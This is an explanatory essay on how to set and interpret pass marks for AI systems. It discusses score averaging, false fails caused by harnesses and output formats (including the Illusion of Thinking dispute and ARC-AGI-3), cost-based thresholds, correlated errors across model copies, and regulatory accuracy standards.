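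Comparing a model's scores on published and new questions can help detect contamination. In the medical genetics study, the models did equally well on both, which suggests that they had not simply memorised the published answers. But different models also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. This could be due to overlapping training data or to shared misconceptions learned from different texts. Agreement among five models may therefore be much weaker evidence for a diagnosis than agreement among five doctors who reached it independently.

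### What an average leaves out

Averaging test results can hide a serious weakness in an AI system, even when the test is uncontaminated and has plenty of easy questions. *A Definition of AGI* shows how large such a weakness can be. It divides human thinking into ten broad abilities, based on a leading psychological theory of intelligence, and gives each up to 10 points. A total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult.

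| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities and none in another. The nearest human equivalent might be someone with profound amnesia, who can discuss a problem intelligently but won't remember the conversation the next day. An employer who saw only the total score of 57 wouldn't know that the system couldn't learn the job the way a new recruit does.

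The definition avoids this problem at its own pass mark of 100, because a system can reach it only with full marks in everything. The problem arises when someone sets a lower threshold or reads 57 as more than halfway to a human mind. The project's website still listed scores for only these two models in August 2026, so the zero for memory storage is weak evidence about more recent systems.

Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He replaces it with a family of averages. If *s* is the score for one of *n* abilities, the average is

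M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalise weak abilities more heavily. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and when *p* is −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than in the table.)

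The new measure depends heavily on the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3 points, its ordinary total would rise by 3, but Fourati's measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. Such a large increase is reasonable if a system without long-term memory is nearly useless and a system with a little is not, but someone would have to show this for a particular use. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the new measure, because ARC-AGI-2 contains only one kind of puzzle.

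Averages can also give some subjects more weight than anyone intended. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a ten-point improvement in law raises the total nearly six times as much as the same improvement in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise a model's score above a human baseline by training it on law, without improving its chemistry. Romero and colleagues would report a separate level for each ability rather than an average.

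### Are human tests the wrong instrument?

Sühr and colleagues argue that a human intelligence or personality test is unsuitable for a language model unless researchers first show that it measures the same thing in models as in people. No choice of average would solve this problem, they argue. In their view, the test is as unsuitable as a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

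The technical requirement is *measurement invariance*. It means that two test-takers with the same amount of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model, the answer to item *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the test-taker's trait, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on that trait, αᵢ is a fixed starting level and εᵢ is random variation. Researchers can estimate these values separately for people and for models. If the values of λᵢ differ, the same total doesn't have the same meaning in both groups.

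Personality tests show how a model can get a human-looking score by accident. Suppose a model chooses 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for every statement. Half of the statements are reversed, such as "I am quiet" on a test of extraversion, so examiners score those answers as 2, and the model's average is 3. In one human sample, the averages for the traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have a fairly typical personality.

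The argument is strongest for claims about a trait, such as "this model is as intelligent as a graduate". It is weaker when the test is the work itself. If a model adds up a thousand invoices correctly, the work is done, whether or not the model has anything like human numeracy. Most professional exams fall in between, because they test only some of the work and employers have to infer how well the candidate would do the rest.

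Romero and colleagues reply that people and AI systems do tend to make errors on the same things, if researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They cite Zhou and colleagues' results and METR's finding that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. If this holds widely, a system that answers hard questions correctly should usually manage the easier ones.

Other studies have found anything from a moderate correlation to none between what people and models find difficult. A correlation of 1 would mean that people and models rank the material in the same order of difficulty, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of language task and language, and found a correlation of 0.52 on average and 0.47 for GPT-5. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.34 with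 a human difficulty rating. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found weak positive correlations for a set of school science questions, but mostly zero or negative correlations for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found a similar mismatch in the marking of pupils' work, where the short answers that human markers disagree on are not reliably the ones that language models mark badly. People tend to disagree when the marking scheme is vague, while models often have trouble with children's spelling.

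These findings conflict partly because the tests cover different ranges of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used additions of one to a hundred digits, and almost any solver would do better at the easy end of such a wide range. A professional exam covers a much narrower range, where smaller differences between human and machine difficulty can change which questions rank as harder. The measures of human difficulty also vary in quality. Some classify the kind of thinking a question needs, which is only loosely related to how many people get it wrong, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that easy questions are hard for models.

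A correlation of 0.34 is still too low to justify relying on a pass. Human ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in how the problems rank in difficulty for models, so someone who knows that people find a problem easy still can't predict with much confidence whether a model will solve it. An employer can assume that a human candidate who answers the hard questions correctly can also handle the routine ones, but needs to check an AI system's performance on routine questions separately, and the exam may contain very few of them.

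## When does a failing score understate what an AI system can do?

An AI system can fail an exam despite having the ability the exam tests. A language model may work out the right answer but give it in a format that the marking program doesn't recognise, just as a student who knows the material may panic. An examiner who doesn't look for incidental causes will mistake these false fails for a lack of ability.

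### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a person knows, from *performance*, what the person does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know the past tense of "swim". They also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, because these overload their working memory.

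In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, which psychologists who study babies rely on. Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity. Yet they drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, probably because they can't yet control their hands well.

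A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract could not have been the only obstacle.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

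- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program label a cat as a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, it took visible, dog-like changes to fool the programs, and people who glimpsed those pictures tended to see a dog too.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a similar list agreed with such programs more often than chance would predict.
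- **Fit the task to each.** As a photograph is cropped, people recognise the object in it until the patch reaches a certain size, and then suddenly can't. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

A machine's failure can sometimes hold up after the obvious alternative explanations are ruled out. In a 2018 study, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The study is too old to be a guide to current models.

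### Incidental causes of failure

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to language models' successes. Researchers question whether a success reflects real competence, but they treat a failure as a sign that the model lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for blaming a failure on missing competence when something incidental caused it.

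A system may fail a test because the test demands a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked fairly small language models which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. They also measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that in false-belief tests, a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the highest probability to the right ending of the story.

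The model may also have too little computation to reach an answer it could otherwise find. In one experiment, a model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The researchers varied how many times the model repeated an internal processing step. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more, with nothing else about the model changed, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

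Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. For example, small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, sometimes develop a general method but keep making mistakes until they lose the answers they memorised earlier.

Almost any failure could be excused in one of these ways, so the excuse needs testing. A dispute about analogy puzzles shows how hard such testing can be. In 2023, Webb and others reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, and that the models counted badly unless they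 could run code.

If models that can run code solve the new puzzles, counting was probably the obstacle. The original result would then be a false fail if the claim is about analogical reasoning. But an employer whose work involves both analogies and counting would still have a system that can't do the work without a tool.

### The nested-grammar re-test

In 2022, Lakretz and others compared people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty". The test-taker has to match "are" to "keys" despite the nouns in between. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

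However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few worked examples at the start of each prompt. The models then did at least as well as the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models something about the task, but the training could have taught people something about it too. The original comparison was partly between prepared people and unprepared models. If its designers had set a pass threshold at the human score, the models would have failed because of a difference in preparation that had little to do with grammar.

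### Inhuman methods and idealised people

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a machine can have an ability even if it reaches the right answers in a way no human does. Some people deny this, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*. In their view, a model that adds numbers by a general method no person uses can still add, because the method works on sums it has never seen, unlike a memorised table of sums.

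One objection is that human thinking should be the standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human thinking is a sensible place to start looking, but that defining competence to include the human mechanism settles whether an AI system is competent before anyone tests it.

An AI system that solves problems differently from people may fail on questions that examiners never thought to include, which is a reason to test it more widely. But the difference alone doesn't justify concluding, before those tests, that the system lacks the ability.

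People can also judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, a bias that Buckner (2021) calls *anthropofabulation* in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*. For example, critics say that neural networks need far too much practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that people also learn from many more examples than common sense supposes. He also argues that human decisions are opaque, in reply to the criticism that networks are inscrutable.

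The same bias can raise a pass threshold. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may expect near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips. Even a threshold based on practitioners' scores can exceed what practitioners achieve. In ClinConsensus, at least half of the physicians' own answers would have missed the medical threshold. But human baselines are often too low as well, for example when they come from underpaid crowd workers.

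### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known recent claim that a failure revealed a deep limitation in AI models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a program checked every move.

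One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models' accuracy declined as the researchers added disks, then fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output length limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

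Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says was mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He objected that the test required models to write out every move. At about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per move, a long enough answer exceeds the 64,000 tokens the models could produce. Longer answers also give models more chances to make small errors. The last column of the table shows the chance of a perfect answer if a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

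| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Exceeds the limit |

A model with a steady error rate of 1% per move would appear to lose the ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle between five and ten disks, although it would be no worse at choosing a move.

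Lawsen also found that some puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that a boat for *k* people can get *N* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Apple's boat held three people, so puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible, but the researchers included them and counted every attempt as a failure. A model that correctly declared such a puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

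Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because the models had mostly failed on much smaller puzzles. They failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255, after using only a small part of the available tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes too early for the token limit to explain it. He suggests that models stopped because they predicted the answer would be too long, and he quotes model output that gives this reason. This could explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it contains a wrong move near the beginning.

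A steady error rate doesn't fit the results well either. At a steady rate, a model that typically went wrong around move 40 would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

The two sides also disagree about what would count as solving the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. They compare writing a program to using software in an exam on solving integrals by hand. They had also given models the method and asked them only to carry it out, and the models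 failed at about the same point as without it.

The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long sequences of exact steps in text, not that their reasoning was an illusion. This limit matters for jobs that require such sequences without a computer, but few jobs do. Neither side tested people, and many adults who understand the Tower of Hanoi might make a mistake when writing out 255 moves. When METR's human professionals gave up early on long tasks, Kwa and colleagues treated the resulting score as artificially low, whereas Apple's researchers took models' reduced effort on hard puzzles as evidence of a fundamental limit.

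### What the surrounding software can change

The harness around a model can also cause a false fail. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The model could evidently read the grid and send valid commands, so the failure without the harness had another cause. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

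GPT-6 Astra's results also rose sharply with a less specialised aid, the Provider Adapter harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
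|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, the score hardly changes, and the run at the maximum setting cost about a third less. This suggests Astra could work out the games but, in the Standard harness, forgot much of what it had worked out from one move to the next. If the pass mark were 67%, roughly the most an average person could have scored on five of the public games, Astra would fail at every setting in the Standard harness and pass at every setting with the Provider Adapter.

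### Whose competence does a harness show?

A harness can also supply the competence that the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. In less extreme cases, a developer who knows the games can write strategies into the harness or choose tools that suit the games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the resulting score partly measures the developer's intelligence, and that the performance may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

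The people who supplied the human baseline had no such help. They had not seen the games before arriving at the test centre, received no briefing on strategy, and had no external tools. ARC Prize therefore keeps results from specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard and lists them separately, as reported by the developers. Its principle is that a generally intelligent system should not need someone to prepare it for each new kind of task.

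*ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. The results were extremely uneven, and the paper concludes that success on games the developers had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. Its example, the Duke harness's results on tr87 and bp35, only half supports this, because neither game was among the three and the harness apparently worked on one of them.

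This argument is strong against purpose-built aids. The jump from 0.0% to 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could play the game once it had a suitable strategy. But the test was designed to measure whether the model could find the strategy itself, and the jump doesn't show that it could.

This argument is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which has no knowledge of the games built into it. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so letting a model do the same arguably makes conditions more equal for people and models. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard one, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between developers' models.

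Other aids go beyond anything the human participants had. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze-solvers and other tools for itself. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. An employer can test the whole product it would use without deciding where that boundary lies, but someone who wants to compare the model's own ability with a person's has to decide what counts as part of the model.

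### Tests that tell the two apart

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. Her six principles are to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study errors.

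The classic control experiment tested Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or he couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop.

Testers can use a similar control to see how much a harness contributes, by giving the same harness to a much weaker model. If that model also passes, the harness probably supplies most of the solution. If only the stronger model passes, its own ability must matter, though the harness may still supply part of the solution. Testers can check for an incidental obstacle by removing it and changing nothing else, as Lampinen tried to do by adding examples.

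The same test can overstate or understate what a model can do, depending on the format of the problems. Mitchell and her colleagues gave o3 and two other reasoning models ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the puzzles came as text and a model's grid was correct, it stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so the grids alone overstated how well the models had grasped the ideas. When the puzzles came as images, the models usually failed, but in some cases they stated the right rule and then misjudged something like the size of the grid. A pass mark based only on finished grids would have failed them in those cases for a visual error, even though they had found the rule.

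Unseen tasks are a good test of any explanation for a failure. If a harness removes a general obstacle such as poor memory, it should also help with tasks its developers never saw. If it supplies strategies for particular games, it should help less as tasks become less similar to those games.

A model's errors can suggest why it failed before anyone designs a new test. In a study that Mitchell cites, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unusual string of text than on an equally hard task with a more common answer, which suggests that training biased its output. Apple's researchers suspected a similar cause when models completed long Tower of Hanoi sequences but failed at short River Crossing ones, since larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web.

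One control experiment rarely settles a dispute. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it received help, and found that babies seemed to prefer whichever scene included bouncing. One of the original researchers challenged that result in 2015. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

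## How else can a pass mark be set?

Control experiments can show what produced a score, but someone still has to decide how high the score must be. That decision can start from how serious a mistake would be, or from a description of the abilities a job requires, rather than from how people perform.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose that a correct result is worth *B* and an error costs *C*, both compared with leaving the task undone. A system that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* per task on average, so it is worth using when

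p > C / (B + C)

If paying an invoice correctly gains a company £1 and paying it wrongly loses £9, the system must pay more than 90% of invoices correctly to make the company money. At exactly 90%, the company gains £9 and loses £9 for every ten invoices. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Task | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a label for a holiday photo | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
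| Draft a letter that someone will check | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Pay an invoice | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Set the dose of a dangerous drug | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |

None of these pass marks depends on how well people do the task. If clerks pay 97% of invoices correctly, the 90% pass mark is below human level, and a system that scores 92% is worth running overnight, when no clerk is available. If clerks pay only 80% correctly, the pass mark is above human level, and a system that scores 85% does better than the clerks but still loses money, as they do.

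Human performance matters again when a person would otherwise do the work. If that person succeeds at a rate *h* and costs *k* more per task than the system, the system is the better choice when *p* exceeds *h* − *k*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose a clerk pays 95% of invoices correctly and costs 30p more per invoice. The system then breaks even with the clerk at 92%, where its three extra mistakes per hundred invoices cost £30, the same amount saved by not using the clerk. It must also exceed 90%, or the company would do better to leave the invoices unpaid.

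Choosing *B* and *C* is the difficult part, especially when a system can make two kinds of error. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting the skin cancer melanoma. Melanoma is so rare that a program that called every mole harmless could score about as well.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas. A program that calls every mole harmless is 99.8% accurate but misses all 20. A second program finds 18 of them but raises 500 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%. If one missed melanoma is as bad as 100 false alarms, the first program does as much harm as 2,000 false alarms and the second as much as 700. If one missed melanoma is as bad as 10 false alarms, the totals are 200 and 520, so the first program does less harm. The two programs are equally harmful when one missed melanoma is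 as bad as about 28 false alarms.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people reject any such number, because setting one means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. A human baseline has the same problem, because a developer who sets the bar at dermatologists' overall accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, probably without meaning to.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

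The formula uses an average cost per error, but that cost can rise when many errors happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks who each handle one invoice a day, each with an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong. On almost every day, between 30 and 70 of them make a mistake. The company then replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model that has the same error rate. In the extreme case where the copies always agree, they are all right on 95% of days and all wrong on the other 5%.

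The clerks and the copies both average 50 errors a day, so at £1 gained per correct answer and £9 lost per error, the company makes an average of £500 a day with either. But suppose its accounts department can repair only about 100 errors a day at £9 each, and on a day with more, every error costs £30 because suppliers stop delivering. The clerks almost never have such a day. The copies have one about every three weeks, so with them the company now loses an average of £550 a day. To break even, the copies must be right on 96.8% of days instead of 90%.

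Shared errors also weaken the usual remedy of a second opinion. Two clerks who each err independently on 5% of invoices will both be wrong on 0.25% of them, while two copies of a model with the same error rate will both be wrong on 5% if they always agree. A rival company's model may also help less than expected, since it may share the error, as models did in the medical genetics study.

On the other hand, engineers who find the fault can correct every copy at once, while retraining 1,000 clerks takes months. A shared error should therefore raise the pass mark more the longer it would take someone to notice it. A wrong bank account number might be noticed within days, but a slightly wrong dose might go unnoticed for years.

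### An "appropriate level of accuracy"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves this weighing of errors mainly to the companies that put AI systems on the market. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify a number. This requirement applies to AI systems for uses listed in the Act, in fields such as education and law enforcement, and to products that already need outside approval under European safety law, such as MRI scanners. The European Commission has explained that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, rather than its percentage of correct answers.

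European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard to fill in the details. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure, such as how to choose, measure and document a score, but not to set the threshold. Standards bodies usually avoid value judgments, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

Companies must state which measures they used, justify them, and report accuracy for the groups of people the system is meant for. Most are allowed to assess their own compliance, and authorities can fine companies up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

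Under such a rule, the same melanoma detector can need different levels of accuracy depending on how it is used. If a hospital uses it to replace yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to do better than dermatologists. If family doctors use it as an extra check on patients whom no dermatologist would otherwise see, lower accuracy may be enough. When a system does something nobody did before, there is no human performance to compare it with, so the provider has to judge directly whether the possible harm is acceptable.

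A single number in the Act could not have covered all these cases. But the open wording lets a company choose its own threshold, and the company has an interest in a low one. To dispute the threshold, an inspector has to work out how much weight the company gave to each kind of error. This is harder when the company reports one combined score, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the separate measures.

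### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

The phrase describes how people ought to drive, which is better than how they drive on average. British criminal law already uses nearly the same words to define careless driving, which is driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. If drunk, exhausted or distracted people drove 10% of all miles and caused 40% of crashes, everyone else would crash a third less often per mile than average. A vehicle that crashed 20% less often than average would then be safer than the average driver but still fail the standard.

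This is close to what an Angoff panel does. Officials start with a description of an acceptable driver and then have to find the crash rate that matches it. Accident statistics don't give that rate directly because they mix careful drivers with careless ones.

Showing that a vehicle meets the rate can take a very long time. If careful drivers caused one death per 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without causing one before its makers could say with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Regulators will therefore have to rely partly on minor crashes, simulations and tests of particular situations.

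A good overall crash rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. A vehicle might crash less often than careful drivers and still hit cyclists at dusk in conditions any careful driver could handle. It would pass if officials applied the standard to all crashes together, but fail if they applied it to each kind of situation separately.

### A minimum on every ability

The same choice arises for general abilities. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a test that gives a system a separate result for each of ten faculties and no total. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers first set the system tasks for each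 faculty. The tasks should be unpublished and varied in format, and an independent body should check them.

A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers report what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match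 the best person on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a best score is hard to measure.

A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 5th on memory averages about 90, but it would fail a requirement to reach the median on every faculty. An average makes sense when one ability can make up for another, as when a translator with a small vocabulary is quick with a dictionary. If the work can't be done without a particular ability, as when a doctor has to remember patients from one day to the next, it makes sense to set a minimum for that ability.

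Minimums are much stricter than they sound, because few people are above the median at everything. The table shows the share of people who would reach a given percentile on all ten faculties if scores follow a bell curve. The last column is for a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties.

| Minimum on all ten | Unrelated abilities | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
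| 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 9% |

With correlated abilities, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten faculties. A system that achieved this would be unusually versatile by human standards, so it could be "as good as a typical person" without meeting this requirement. The requirement better suits a claim that the system could stand in for many different people, each in their area of strength. For a single job, an employer could set minimums only for the faculties the job uses, as low as the work allows.

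Requiring ten passes also makes a false fail more likely. If a system is good enough on every faculty and has an independent 95% chance of passing each test, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by using longer tests, or by failing a system only when it is clearly below a minimum.

The protocol is still largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention and learning. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how much a weakness in each faculty matters in real work. They insist that a profile cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

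### Matching a system to a task

A profile would be more useful if it could predict which tasks a system will fail. Several of the researchers who had documented language models' errors on easy questions developed a method for this called ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

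ADeLe rates the task and the system on the same 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and examples for every level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. In one example, someone moves a girl's marble while she is out, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. This question might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

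A language model applied the written scales to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and the researchers then tested 15 models on those questions. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the model's average score of 2.25 is well above the task's average demand of 1.25.

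The scale for length separates tasks that are hard from tasks that are merely long. Ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are correct, are harder to pass than one addition, but they don't require better arithmetic. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, is similar. A separate rating records how easily someone could guess the answer.

These ratings help explain why a model's score on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its score on another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam, but Zhou and colleagues note that a user can't tell from this whether the model will solve a particular problem, easy or hard. According to *ADeLe*, an account by Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

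The researchers trained a small program to predict from a task's ratings whether a given model will succeed. Microsoft reports that the program was right about 88% of the time for models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeeded. If a model solved 85% of the tasks, always predicting success would be right 85% of the time. ADeLe also outperformed other prediction methods, especially on kinds of task that the program had not seen, which is stronger evidence than the 88% figure.

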